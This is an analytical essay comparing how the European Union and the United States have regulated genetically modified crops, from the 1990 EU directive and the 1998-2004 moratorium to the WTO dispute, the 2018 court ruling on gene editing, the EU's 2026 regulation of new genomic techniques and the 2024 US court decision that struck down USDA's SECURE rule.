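The Commission had tried to regulate genetic engineering once before. Kritikos (2007) reconstructs the history in *Institutions and Science in the Authorization of GMO Releases*, using interviews, internal minutes and participants' accounts. In 1978 the Commission's research department proposed a directive that would have required laboratories to notify national authorities of recombinant DNA work and get permission for it. By then scientists were becoming less worried about the risks. The proposal needed unanimous support, and Britain threatened to veto it. In 1982 the Council adopted only a non-binding recommendation that countries register such work.

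Any settled view among Europeans that genetic engineering needed its own law was not strong enough to produce one in 1982. By 1990, some member states had begun to write their own laws, and the Community had set a goal of creating a single market by the end of 1992.

The German parliament set up an inquiry into gene technology in 1984, and Denmark passed a Gene Technology Act in June 1986. By 1989, Schmid reported, both countries banned releases unless the authorities made an exception. Five other countries had some form of oversight but no ban. Ireland, Greece, Italy, Spain and Portugal had no specific rules. A seed company could therefore have faced different rules from one country to the next. biosafety.be's *European Directives relating to GMOs* dates the push for a binding Community law to 1985 and attributes it to the single market. The Commission's industry department wanted common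 rules because it feared that strict national laws would keep products out.

The single market also brought a new voting rule. The Commission based its proposal on Article 100a of the treaty, which let the Council decide by majority, so no government could block the law alone, as Britain had earlier threatened to do. By 1988 the British government supported the proposals in principle anyway, though the responsible minister, John Cope, called the marketing procedure "rather cumbersome" in a Commons debate (Hansard, 1988).

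The Community legislated because it needed a common market, but the Commission could have harmonised the laws on seeds, food and pesticides instead of choosing a trigger based on technique. The Community chose technique partly because a common rule had to replace the Danish and German ones, which already singled out genetic engineering. If it had regulated only products with risky traits, those two countries might have kept their own laws for everything else. The first entry in the directive's annex also refers to the recombinant DNA techniques covered by the 1982 recommendation. That recommendation was about laboratory work, where a rule based on method makes sense because there is no finished product to examine. The United States had started from the same kind of laboratory rule but gave responsibility for crops to agencies that regulated products.

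### A contest between departments

The rest of the explanation is who drafted the directive. The Commission gave the task to its environment department, DG XI, which had about 50 staff until 1987 and no biotechnology specialists. Officials in the research and industry departments, which had worked on the subject for longer, later described the choice to Kritikos as an "organisational paradox". One industry official recalled that DG XI got the role partly because nobody else was much inclined to object. European biotechnology companies, which had the most to lose, did not set up a strong lobby of their own in Brussels until 1989, a year after the draft appeared.

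DG XI did have experience with dangerous chemicals. Since the early 1980s, European law had required companies to notify an authority before they sold a new chemical, while chemicals already on the market went on a list of existing substances. The GMO directive similarly requires prior notification for new techniques and exempts familiar ones. Its drafters thought of GMOs as something like pollutants that could reproduce. They drew on ecologists who argued that nobody could predict from a plant's DNA alone how it would behave in a field.

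Schmid made a related argument to Parliament, listing disasters caused by introduced species. A fungus that arrived in North America around 1900 destroyed the American chestnut across a million square kilometres, and the Nile perch devastated the other fish of Lake Victoria. Neither species was engineered, but both are good evidence that a released organism can do irreversible damage. They are weaker evidence about maize, which depends on farmers to sow it. Schmid accepted that authorities could regard crops as recoverable if they did not spread, cross with wild species or gain a competitive advantage from the modification.

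The research department sided with the molecular biologists. Its officials argued that genetic engineering was more precise than older breeding and that scientists would learn fastest from field trials, including their mistakes. In European Voice (1997), Mark Cantley, who ran the department's biotechnology unit from 1984 to 1992, described twenty years of biosafety regulation as misdirected energy and complained of laws made in a display of "institutional turf-building".

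Cantley was on the losing side, so his account needs some caution, but Kritikos's interviews and documents support much of it. They also show that Cantley's own department had done the same thing in the late 1970s, when it used the supposed need for safety rules to establish its authority over a new field while several scientific bodies were advising against regulation.

Both the molecular biologists and the ecologists of Jasanoff's account had allies in the Commission. Both sides could cite a 1986 report by the OECD, a group of industrialised countries. The report recommended assessing releases case by case and in stages, as DG XI wanted, but it also found "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on recombinant organisms. Framing strongly influenced what DG XI wrote, but officials across the Commission framed the issue in more than one way, and the choice of drafter helped decide which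 framing got into the law.

### What Parliament and the ministers changed

DG XI had to compromise with the other departments before the Commission published its *Proposal for a Council Directive* in May 1988. The draft required consent for experimental releases of any GMO, but its marketing rules exempted medicines, food, animal feed, and plants and animals used in agriculture. A company would therefore have needed permission under the directive to test GM maize, but not to sell it.

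Schmid objected that the Commission had exempted these products without proposing to amend the laws that governed their sale. His committee deleted the exemption, and the ministers left it out of the final text, exempting only products covered by another Community law with a similar environmental risk assessment. For crops this was a major amendment, although Kritikos writes that Parliament and the Council made no major amendments to the Commission's proposal. As late as 1988, Europe could have ended up with a special law for field trials and ordinary product laws for the sale of seed, which would have been much closer to the American system.

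The committee had wanted a far stricter law. In April 1989 it voted by 15 to 0, with three abstentions, to require applicants to prove that a release would have no negative impact. Applicants would also have had to carry insurance and show that the release's goal was socially desirable and that there was no better way to reach it. Until 1994, authorities could have approved a product only if the organisms could be recovered afterwards. The committee also wanted to base the directive on the treaty's environment articles, which allowed countries to keep stricter rules.

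The ministers accepted almost none of the committee's proposals. They kept the single-market basis and the ban on national obstacles to approved products. But they adopted a definition of a GMO very close to the committee's, and a statement that companies must first test products in the ecosystems those products could affect. The committee would have removed both the list of techniques and the reference to older methods' safety record. Without those, its broad definition might also have covered plants bred with radiation.

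The test of social desirability is the clearest example in this history of what Jasanoff calls a programme framing. It would have required regulators to ask what genetic engineering was for and whether society needed it. Parliament's environment committee endorsed the idea with no votes against, but it had no effect on the trigger or on the grounds for consent.

### The law came before the mass opposition

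European hostility to GM food does not explain the 1990 directive, because food from GM crops reached European shops only in the mid-1990s. In *European Responses to Biotechnology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2001), Cantley and his Commission colleague Patrice Laget link the divergence between European and American public attitudes to the growing influence of green parties in the 1990s and to food scares such as mad cow disease.

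The draft directive attracted little attention. When the Commons debated it in November 1988, the Labour MP Allan Roberts remarked that the press gallery would have been full if the subject had been nuclear power. Several of his colleagues were alarmed by the technology, but they were at least as worried that majority voting would take the decision away from Parliament. One of them said the Community hardly needed better crop yields, since it was already destroying more than a million tonnes of fruit a year.

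Consumer opposition in the late 1990s therefore cannot have caused the choice made in 1990. This is a problem for popular accounts of the transatlantic split, but less so for Jasanoff, who looks for framings mainly in institutions and their advisers.

There was also some organised opposition in the 1980s. Voters elected eleven Green members to the European Parliament in 1984, seven of them from Germany. In 1986 a few cautious field tests of bacteria, run under a Community programme to assess the risks, provoked protests in Germany and France. In February 1987 the Parliament asked for a ban on releases until binding rules were in place. Even Cantley and Laget write that many Europeans thought the level of public concern made special legislation necessary. Campaigners could therefore have been a cause, although the timing rules out shoppers.

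A sociotechnical imaginary has to be more than the view of campaigners, however, and it is hard to find a common European vision in the 1980s. The Commission was promoting biotechnology as an industry while one of its smaller departments drafted rules that treated it as an environmental hazard. Five of the twelve countries had not regulated releases.

The idea works better for Denmark and Germany, where worries about the technology led to early national restrictions. The single market then gave the other ten countries a reason to accept common rules, whether or not they shared those worries. In this way, a framing held strongly in two countries could help determine the form of regulation in all twelve. By the time public opposition came, the law already required consent for every GM crop and allowed any one government to force a decision at Community level.

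## Europe's moratorium, the trade dispute and rival explanations of the split

The EU approved GMOs slowly under the 1990 directive. By 1998 it had authorised 18 for sale, including a herbicide-tolerant soya bean from the American company Monsanto and several kinds of maize. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) reports that the way seemed clear for GM food until 1996, and that many people in industry and the Commission hoped the special law would prevent public opposition. Approvals stopped in 1998 and did not resume until 2004.

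### From mad cow disease to a halt in approvals

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986, and ministers spent the next decade telling people that beef was safe. In March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that the disease had probably infected humans, as a new and fatal form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. He added that the risk from eating beef was by then likely to be extremely small. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* points out that people had already seen regulators fail in the 1980s, when hospitals in many countries gave patients blood contaminated with HIV. Courts in Western Europe and Japan later convicted several officials.

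That autumn American farmers harvested their first large crop of Monsanto's soya. Exporters mixed it with ordinary soya, and the first cargoes reached European ports at the end of the year. The beans had no connection with BSE, and the EU had approved them in the spring. But manufacturers put soya in a large share of processed food, and European law did not yet require labels, so shoppers had no way to avoid the modified beans.

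In January 1997 the Commission used its power to act without the Council's agreement and approved an insect-resistant maize that most governments had declined to support. Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks under the clause on provisional restrictions.

Supermarkets also turned against GM food, most visibly in Britain. Sainsbury's tomato paste with a GM label had sold well, Nettleton (1999) recalled in an angry commentary for American food scientists after the chain dropped GM food altogether. A smaller rival, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, had already promised to remove GM ingredients from its products. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell 2000) reports that the other chains followed mainly to protect their competitive position, less out of concern about safety. Their withdrawal made shoppers more anxious. Focus group members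 told Gaskell's team that they had evidently been eating unsafe food for years without being told.

The halt in approvals was never written into law, so sources date its start differently. Marris and colleagues put the last authorisation in April 1998, while the United States later counted from October of that year. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority. The halt ended in May 2004, when the governments again failed to agree and the Commission alone authorised a GM sweetcorn for use as food.

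### Stricter rules with the same trigger

Directive 2001/18/EC replaced the 1990 directive while the moratorium was still in force. It requires governments to follow the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protective measures. The 1990 directive had referred only to preventive action. Under the new directive, consent to sell a GMO lasts at most ten years, the company must monitor the product after its release, and authorities must consult the public about field trials.

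The 2001 directive also settled the argument over herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape, in which British regulators had counted only the plant's direct effects. Risk assessments must now cover delayed and indirect effects, including those caused by changes in how farmers manage their fields. But the legislators left the definition of a GMO and the lists of techniques almost unchanged, and kept the exemption for mutagenesis.

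Two regulations on food followed in 2003. One created a central procedure for approving GM food and animal feed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), a new agency that the EU had set up after the food scares, assesses each application. The other regulation requires every company in the supply chain to tell its customer in writing when a product contains or comes from GMOs, and to keep the record for five years. Food with GM ingredients needs a label unless the GM material is accidental and makes up no more than 0.9% of the ingredient.

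These rules also cover refined oil from GM soya, even when no laboratory can find modified DNA or protein in it and inspectors can tell it from ordinary soya oil only by its paperwork. In this respect, the EU's 2003 rules were more process-based than its 1990 rules. However, meat and milk from animals given GM feed need no label, which suits European livestock farmers, who depend on imported soya.

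Under the new procedure, governments still failed to reach a qualified majority for or against new products, so the Commission kept approving imports by itself and taking the blame. In 2015 a further directive let each country ban the cultivation of a GM crop on its own territory. A government may cite land use, farm policy or socioeconomic effects, as long as its reasons do not contradict EFSA's assessment of the environmental risks. By October of that year, 17 countries and four regions of other countries had opted out.

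The EU therefore kept the 1990 trigger even though it completely rewrote the law around it. This is weak evidence of lock-in, because Europeans had become more suspicious of GM crops in the meantime and had little reason to want a narrower trigger.

American farmers now grow far more GM crops than European farmers. By September 2013 USDA had released 96 GM plants from its oversight, after which farmers could grow them freely. The EU has approved only one new GM crop for cultivation since 1998, a starch potato in 2010. Its maker soon withdrew it, and a court annulled the approval. Since then European farmers have grown a single GM crop commercially, the insect-resistant maize MON 810, which the EU approved in 1998. In 2019 American farmers planted about 71.5 million hectares of GM crops, according to ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology. Farmers in the EU planted about 112,000 hectares,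 nearly all in Spain. But the EU has approved dozens of GM crops for import, so the gap in the use of GM animal feed is much smaller.

### What the WTO panel decided

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Jasanoff quotes the American trade representative, Robert Zoellick, accusing European leaders of ignoring reason and science and of sending a "devastating signal" to developing countries. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States also told the WTO panel that the moratorium had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict trade in GM products.

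The EU denied ever having had a general moratorium, but the WTO panel disagreed in its September 2006 report. The WTO (2006) summarises the panel's findings on the three kinds of measure in dispute.

| Measure | Did it break WTO rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General halt in approvals, from June 1999 to at least August 2003 | Yes | Undue delay |
| Handling of 27 particular products | Yes, for 24 of them | Undue delay |
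| Bans by individual countries on products the EU had approved | Yes, all of them | No adequate risk assessment |

The EU lost on the moratorium only because it had unduly delayed processing applications, which the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health forbids. The agreement also requires a country to base its protective measures on a risk assessment. According to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law, the panel did not consider the moratorium such a measure, because the EU had not applied it to reach its chosen level of protection. The EU therefore did not need a risk assessment to justify the halt.

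The national bans did count as protective measures. The agreement allows provisional restrictions when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, but the panel found nothing to show that the evidence on these products was insufficient. The governments had not produced assessments that supported their bans.

According to *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a lawyer's digest of the interim report, the panel said it had not examined several questions, including whether GM products are safe, whether the EU may require approval before sale, and whether GM products are "like" conventional ones. Likeness matters because trade law forbids a country to treat imports worse than like products of its own. If GM maize is like any other maize, a law that singles it out because of how breeders made it could be discriminatory. Argentina had argued along these lines, according to the contents list of the panel's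 report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006). So the panel could have ruled on the difference between process-based and product-based regulation but did not.

Europe could comply by handling applications faster, without changing what triggers regulation. The Oakland Institute, a think tank critical of GM crops, stressed that the complainants had not challenged the European law itself. That is true, but it also means the panel did not examine or approve the law. Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, lists the dispute as pending.

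### What Europeans objected to

Marris and colleagues set out to learn why people disliked GM crops. Between September 1998 and October 1999 they held 55 focus group sessions, 11 in each of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They recruited groups they expected to disagree with one another. They also asked officials, companies and campaigners what the public thought, to compare their answers with what the focus groups said.

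To the researchers' surprise, the groups used much the same arguments in all five countries, and these hardly changed over the year, although the public dispute became far more intense in Britain and France. Most participants were ambivalent. They knew little about genetics, but their objections seldom rested on mistakes about it. They wanted to know why anybody needed these crops, who would benefit, whether regulators could stand up to large companies, and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They did not demand zero risk. They assumed that scientists could not foresee every effect of a new technology, and they distrusted officials who denied any uncertainty.

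Officials and companies often blamed BSE for the public's loss of trust. The participants often mentioned BSE too, but as a typical example of how regulators behave, alongside many other cases of mismanagement. Marris and colleagues therefore doubt that better public relations would have helped. No Americans took part in their study, which is an important gap when comparing continents because Americans might have asked the same questions.

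The best source of figures on public opinion is the Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular survey. In 1999 interviewers asked 16,082 people across the EU whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether it should be encouraged. Gaskell found that only three combinations of answers were common. Supporters saw a use as beneficial and safe, risk-tolerant supporters saw it as risky but worthwhile, and opponents rejected it on all four counts. Among people with one of these three patterns, the share opposed to GM food rose from 39% in 1996 to 53% in 1999.

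The 53% overstates the opposition because it excludes everyone who gave mixed answers or none. Among all respondents, opponents of GM food rose only from 20% to 24%, while supporters of both kinds fell from 32% to 21%. Europe's shift in these years was thus mostly a loss of support, and many people ended up with no settled view. Genetic modification was also a low priority for most people. It ranked ninth, with 18.1%, among eleven concerns that pollsters offered Europeans in 1999, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*.

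Opinion also varied widely between countries. Among Greeks with a clear pattern of answers, 81% were opponents of GM food, compared with 25% in the Netherlands. Greece, Luxembourg, France and Denmark, four of the five countries whose governments announced the halt in June 1999, were among the five most hostile. Those governments may have been following their voters, but the interviews took place in November, after the announcement, so they don't show what voters thought beforehand. In Greece, campaigners may have changed opinion. Greeks had been fairly favourable to biotechnology in 1996, before an intensive campaign that led to supermarket boycotts.

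In *Science* in 1999, Gaskell and three colleagues compared the 1996 European survey with an American one from 1997 and reported that Americans accepted GM food more readily and trusted their regulators more. But public opinion differed less than the laws did. In Pew Research Center's 2002 survey, *Broad Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods*, 55% of Americans said it was bad to alter fruit and vegetables scientifically, compared with 81% of Germans and 89% of the French. If laws simply followed opinion, the United States would also have had fairly strict rules. *Seeds, food and trade wars*, a comparison of polls on both continents, argues that public opinion probably did not lead to the WTO case and that interest groups may have intensified the conflict.

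### Explanations that begin in the 1990s

Food scares are the most popular explanation of Europe's strictness, and the timing supports it. Support for GM food fell in the three years after the BSE announcement. Europeans were also much more hostile to GM food than to GM crops, as one would expect if they worried mainly about what they ate. Gaskell thinks BSE and the lack of labels may account for this difference.

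The United States had its own scare, which directly involved GM food. In 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize that the EPA had approved only for animals, in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Jasanoff notes that the American framework survived several costly episodes of contamination, although they eventually led to stricter controls. The comparison with BSE is imperfect, since BSE killed people and was a far worse scandal. Still, StarLink suggests that the effect of a scare depends on how much people already trust regulators and on what regulators can do about it.

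Other scholars look at who stood to gain or lose. The political scientist Thomas Bernauer argued in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003) that European campaigners could exploit public anger, while producers were divided. Retailers and food manufacturers gained little from GM ingredients and had brands to protect, so they stopped supporting the biotechnology companies. In the United States, farmers were already growing the crops profitably and continued to support the companies. Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), add that a few large chains dominated European food retailing and sold many own-brand goods, so activists who frightened one chain could influence the whole market.

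The best evidence for this view is that the same mechanism worked in the United States where conditions allowed it. Monsanto's insect-resistant potato had full approval, but the company stopped selling it in 2001, without any regulator's involvement, after fast-food chains and processors refused to buy it. Gaskell mentions that American baby food makers also switched to non-GM ingredients. But the last European approvals of 1998 came before most large British chains had changed their policy, so the retailers did more to prolong the halt than to start it.

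David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, sees GM crops as one example of a much wider change. His book *The politics of precaution* argues that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that European rules have been stricter since. In an earlier essay for the French policy institute IDDRI, he discusses three causes: regulatory failures such as BSE, political changes, and the growing role of the EU.

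Vogel, like most scholars before him, built his case from well-known disputes. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, objected that a few famous cases can give a false picture of a continent. They found 403 lists of risks in the research literature and merged the entries into 2,878 separate risks, ranging from workplace accidents to terrorism. They drew 100 of these at random, and two researchers separately judged which side had the stricter rules on each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004. For each year, a risk scored +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 for a tie. The team gave less weight to judgements it was unsure about.

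Over the whole period, the average score was 0.04 with these weights and −0.02 without them, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. The weighted score rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five, equivalent to three of the hundred risks switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Europe became stricter relative to the United States on 21 risks, and the reverse happened on 14. The team recorded no difference in any year for 33 risks, but it had found no information on 12 of those.

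The method has limits that matter for GM crops. It records which side is stricter but not by how much, so a crop that one continent plants everywhere and the other hardly plants at all would count no more than a small difference in a safety standard. The team compared the wording of rules but not their enforcement, and usually scored a tie when the two sides used different kinds of instrument, so the results provide almost no information about regulatory form.

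Even so, the study makes it hard to explain the GM case by a general European habit of caution. Any such habit was slight and recent. The Commission's environment department drafted the GMO directive between 1986 and 1988, before the shift that Vogel describes and that Hammitt and colleagues could barely detect. A 2011 book by much the same research group reaches a similar conclusion. In *The Reality of Precaution*, a synopsis of that book, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) say that both sides apply precaution selectively, to different risks.

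These three explanations can account for why a law that let products through in 1996 let almost none through after 1998, and why legislators then made it stricter. The choice of trigger in 1990 needs a different explanation, because the Council adopted the directive years before the BSE announcement and the arrival of GM food in shops.

### Explanations that reach back to 1990

Jasanoff's explanation, based on political culture, does account for the original choice. In her account, British policymakers were more precautionary than American ones before most people had heard of BSE, and the idea of regulating only products never took hold in Britain. She also finds that citizens of different countries expect different kinds of proof. Americans trust expert claims that have survived open challenge, for example in court. The British want a demonstration that ordinary people can see and understand,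 and Germans want to know that every relevant point of view was represented on the committee.

Her account explains well what Britain did next. From 1999 the government had farmers grow GM crops beside conventional ones in dozens of fields, so that scientists could count the weeds and insects. The herbicides used with GM beet and spring oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than those used with the conventional crops. The government also held a national debate called *GM Nation?*, while American regulators thought neither the trials nor a debate was necessary.

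Polls on general attitudes to science give the cultural explanation only mixed support. According to the National Science Board, which advises the US government, 61% of Europeans but only 38% of Americans agreed that science makes life change too fast. Americans, however, were more likely than Europeans to say that people depend too much on science and not enough on faith. *Public Attitudes About Specific S&T-Related Issues* reports that by 2005 about seven in ten Americans and almost two-thirds of Europeans viewed biotechnology in general favourably. Those figures are inconsistent with a culture hostile to biotechnology, but Jasanoff's claim is about how people expect the state to handle risk, which these polls did not measure.

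The focus groups are a more serious difficulty for the cultural explanation. If British, German and French citizens expected different kinds of proof, Marris and colleagues should have heard different complaints in each country, but they mostly heard the same ones. Culture also changes slowly, so it does not easily explain why European policy changed in about two years. Germany, the most cautious country in Jasanoff's account, became relatively more favourable to biotechnology between 1996 and 1999, just as the EU was shutting down approvals. BSE damaged the authority of British experts, though political culture may explain why the damage was so severe.

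The EU's institutions can explain part of the split. In 1990 the need for a single market gave ten countries a reason to accept a common law whose trigger resembled those Denmark and Germany already had. After 1998 the voting rules let five governments with about a third of the votes block any approval in the Council. An American state had no comparable power over federal approvals. This difference would have mattered even if public opinion had been the same on both continents.

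But a minority of governments could not block approvals by votes alone, because the Commission could still act by itself, as it had with the maize it approved in January 1997. The moratorium lasted because the Commission, after the BSE scandal and the protests over that maize, chose not to use this power again until new rules on labels and traceability were in place. It therefore depended both on EU procedures, which let a few hostile governments hold up approvals, and on the food scares and campaigns that made the Commission unwilling to override them.

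## Gene editing as a test of whether the two forms would last

A breeder who uses CRISPR usually puts a guide molecule and an enzyme into a plant cell. The guide matches a chosen stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts the DNA there. The cell repairs the cut but often loses or adds a few nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. If this disables a gene that the breeder wanted to switch off, the edit has worked. Some breeders add foreign genes so that the cell makes the enzyme itself. They can remove these genes by crossing the plant and keeping only the offspring that inherited the edit but not the foreign genes.

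Radiation also deletes nucleotides, but at random, so a breeder may have to search thousands of seedlings for one useful mutation. Both methods can produce the same change. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) refers to a 2023 report in which the EU's GMO laboratories stressed that no test can distinguish products with identical DNA sequences. A European inspector might therefore be unable to tell whether GMO law applied to a bag of seed. USDA had a different problem, because its 1987 rule depended on the presence of DNA from a plant pest, and an edited plant may contain none.

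### The Court of Justice and the edited cabbage

European law has exempted mutagenesis from the GMO rules since 1990 without defining it, and gene editing is a way of causing mutations. Confédération paysanne, a French small farmers' union, and eight other associations challenged France's version of the exemption in the country's highest administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the directive. According to Reuters' *Top EU court* (2018), the biotechnology industry argued that much of gene editing differed little from the radiation breeding that had been standard since the 1950s.

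The court's adviser, Advocate General Michal Bobek, had given an opinion fairly favourable to biotechnology. The judges were stricter when they decided case C-528/16 on 25 July 2018. They ruled that all organisms made by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only methods with a long record of conventional use and safety. Methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001, when legislators adopted the current directive, did not qualify.

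This was a reasonable reading, because the legislators had justified the exemption by the safety record of familiar methods. But the text of the exemption does not distinguish between older and newer methods of mutagenesis, so other judges might have exempted many edited plants from the GMO rules in 2018.

Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, was growing a gene-edited cabbage when the court ruled. He told *Nature* that he had photographed it before and after the ruling, and that the same plant had become a GMO overnight. He wondered whether he now had to remove it. EU Law Analysis (2018), a legal blog that retells the story, reports that other scientists called the judgment "catastrophic" or "absurd". European Coordination Via Campesina, a small farmers' movement, celebrated it as a historic victory in *Decision of the European Court of Justice on new GMOs* (2018). The French government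 also welcomed it, even though the case had challenged French rules. The government said the ruling would help protect consumers and the environment in line with the precautionary principle, according to Agence Europe's *French government welcomes European Court of Justice's clarification*.

### What the EU changed in 2026

In November 2019 the member governments asked the Commission to study what the judgment meant for the new techniques. The Commission reported in April 2021 that GMO law was "not fit for the purpose" of regulating certain edited plants. It considered the required risk assessments disproportionate or inadequate for many of these plants. It also found the law hard to enforce where nobody could detect the edit, and thought it discouraged products that might make farming more sustainable.

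The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. Parliament settled its first position in April 2024, but the Council took until April 2026. The two institutions adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants, including Jansson's cabbage, remain under the old rules.

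The regulation covers plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis. Targeted mutagenesis changes DNA at a chosen place, as in the CRISPR example. Cisgenesis inserts DNA from the breeders' gene pool, which consists of the plant's own species and any other species breeders can cross with it, sometimes with laboratory help. The regulation excludes animals and microbes because scientists know less about the effects of editing them.

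If the changes to a plant's DNA stay within these limits, the regulation treats the plant as equivalent to a conventional one and so places it in category 1.

| Change | Limit for category 1 |
|---|---|
| Replacing or inserting nucleotides by targeted mutagenesis | At most 20 nucleotides in each change |
| Deleting nucleotides by targeted mutagenesis | Any number |
| Changes by targeted mutagenesis within one protein-coding sequence | At most 3, not counting those in introns and regulatory sequences |
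| Inserting or substituting DNA by cisgenesis | Any length, if the DNA is a continuous sequence from the gene pool and either interrupts none of the plant's own genes or produces a combination already found in the pool |
| All changes together | At most 20 per monoploid genome |

A monoploid genome is one complete set of chromosomes. Bread wheat has six sets, so a category 1 wheat could have up to 120 changes, compared with 40 for a plant with two sets. The legislators based the limits on the changes that occur in nature and in conventional breeding. A deletion can be of any size because large deletions occur without editing. The limits therefore test how closely a plant resembles ordinary plants and provide only indirect evidence of safety.

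Herbicide tolerance or the production of a known insecticidal substance disqualifies a plant, however small the edit. The legislators worried that farmers who grow herbicide-tolerant crops carelessly may end up with resistant weeds or use more herbicide, and that insecticidal plants may harm pollinators. These exclusions depend on what the finished plant does, as a product-based rule would. But the herbicide exclusion applies only to plants made with the new techniques, even though the legislators acknowledged that the problem can arise "regardless of the breeding technique".

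A breeder needs official confirmation that a plant belongs in category 1. Before a field trial, the breeder must send a national authority the plant's DNA sequence data, a description of the technique, and evidence that no foreign DNA remains. The authority has 30 working days to check the plant against the criteria, and the Commission and other governments then have 20 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides after consulting EFSA, the EU's food safety agency. If a plant goes on sale without a European field trial, EFSA checks it and the Commission decides, each within 30 working days.

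Governments lose a good deal of power under this procedure because their representatives can advise the Commission on its draft decision but cannot block it. Under the old rules, five governments had been able to deny new GMOs a majority in the Council. The legislators defended the change by classifying verification as a technical matter that involves no risk assessment.

Once a plant has category 1 status, GMO law no longer applies to it or to food made from it. Breeders can cross it with other plants without a new check, provided they make no further edits. The food will carry no GMO label, but seed bags must be marked "NGT-1" and show an identification number. A public database will list every approved plant. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, although accidental traces will not break the organic rules.

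All other plants made by targeted mutagenesis or cisgenesis fall into category 2. They still need authorisation, a GMO label and paperwork throughout the supply chain, and governments may still ban farmers from growing them. But the regulation lets assessors ask for less data where the changes are familiar and waive monitoring after release. Authorisation normally becomes permanent after its first renewal, whereas the 2001 directive limits each consent to ten years. EFSA aims to give its opinion within six months, or four for crops with favoured traits such as drought tolerance, but herbicide-tolerant plants do not qualify for the faster review.

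Transgenic plants get none of these concessions. The legislators wrote that the inserted gene might pose particular risks, and that they had seen no sign that the existing requirements needed to change.

### USDA's new rule and its defeat in court

USDA began trying to rewrite its 1987 rule in 2004, before gene editing was a practical concern for crop regulators. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) recounts what followed. A 2008 proposal drew more than 88,000 comments, and USDA withdrew it seven years later. USDA published another proposal in January 2017, on the last full day of the Obama administration. It drew only 203 comments, but USDA withdrew it that November, citing fears that it would hinder innovation.

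The third attempt succeeded. In June 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to avoid arbitrary distinctions between similar products made with different technologies. In May 2020 USDA issued the SECURE rule, which shifted the focus from how an engineered plant was made to what its new trait did. The rule exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced. Developers could decide for themselves whether an exemption applied, and could ask USDA to confirm it in writing. The rule also exempted a plant if USDA had already cleared the same trait, working by the same biochemical mechanism, in the same kind of plant. Other engineered plants went through a new review of their risk as plant pests. USDA reported that the revised process took about 41 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026).

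The rule was still partly process-based, since breeders who used radiation didn't have to check whether their plants were exempt. But it ended the odd dependence on pest DNA and focused mainly on the plant's trait.

Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato struck down the rule in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack*. He found two faults in USDA's reasoning.

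One was about weeds. In 2000 Congress had combined USDA's plant laws and widened the department's authority over noxious weeds, defined to include plants that harm farming, public health or the environment. In 2008 and 2017 USDA proposed using this authority on engineered plants, because checking only for plant pests might miss a crop that engineering had made weedy. The 2020 rule dropped the idea without answering the department's earlier concerns. The judge held that the law did not oblige USDA to include weeds, but that the department had to explain why it had changed its position.

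The other fault was in the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could have produced. USDA had relied on a 1989 National Research Council report to argue that these plants were safe enough because conventionally bred plants were. But a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that assuming all conventionally bred crops to have acceptable risks "is not scientifically justified", and USDA never mentioned this conflict when defending the exemption. The same study also found that genetic engineering creates no new categories of risk, so USDA might well have justified the exemption if it had addressed the conflict.

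The plaintiffs lost on several other points. The judge upheld the exemption for traits that USDA had already cleared, because there the department had acknowledged the contrary evidence and cited its thirty years of experience. He also let USDA review plants without requiring field-test data.

USDA asked the judge, in a single sentence, to cancel only the faulty parts of the rule. He thought this might be sensible for the breeding exemption, but USDA had not explained how it would work for the weed problem, so he cancelled the whole rule from that day on. He left in place the exemptions already granted to at least 99 plants, because undoing them risked chaos. USDA's plant health service, APHIS (2024), confirmed that its earlier decisions and permits remained valid.

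The old rule, which was triggered by plant-pest DNA, returned. The plaintiffs had wanted more oversight, but the American Society of Plant Biologists pointed out in its *Policy Update* that the old process had never covered gene-edited crops. It read the ruling as freeing them from regulation altogether. That may be too broad, because the rule would still cover an edited plant with pest DNA, but it is right about an edited plant without any.

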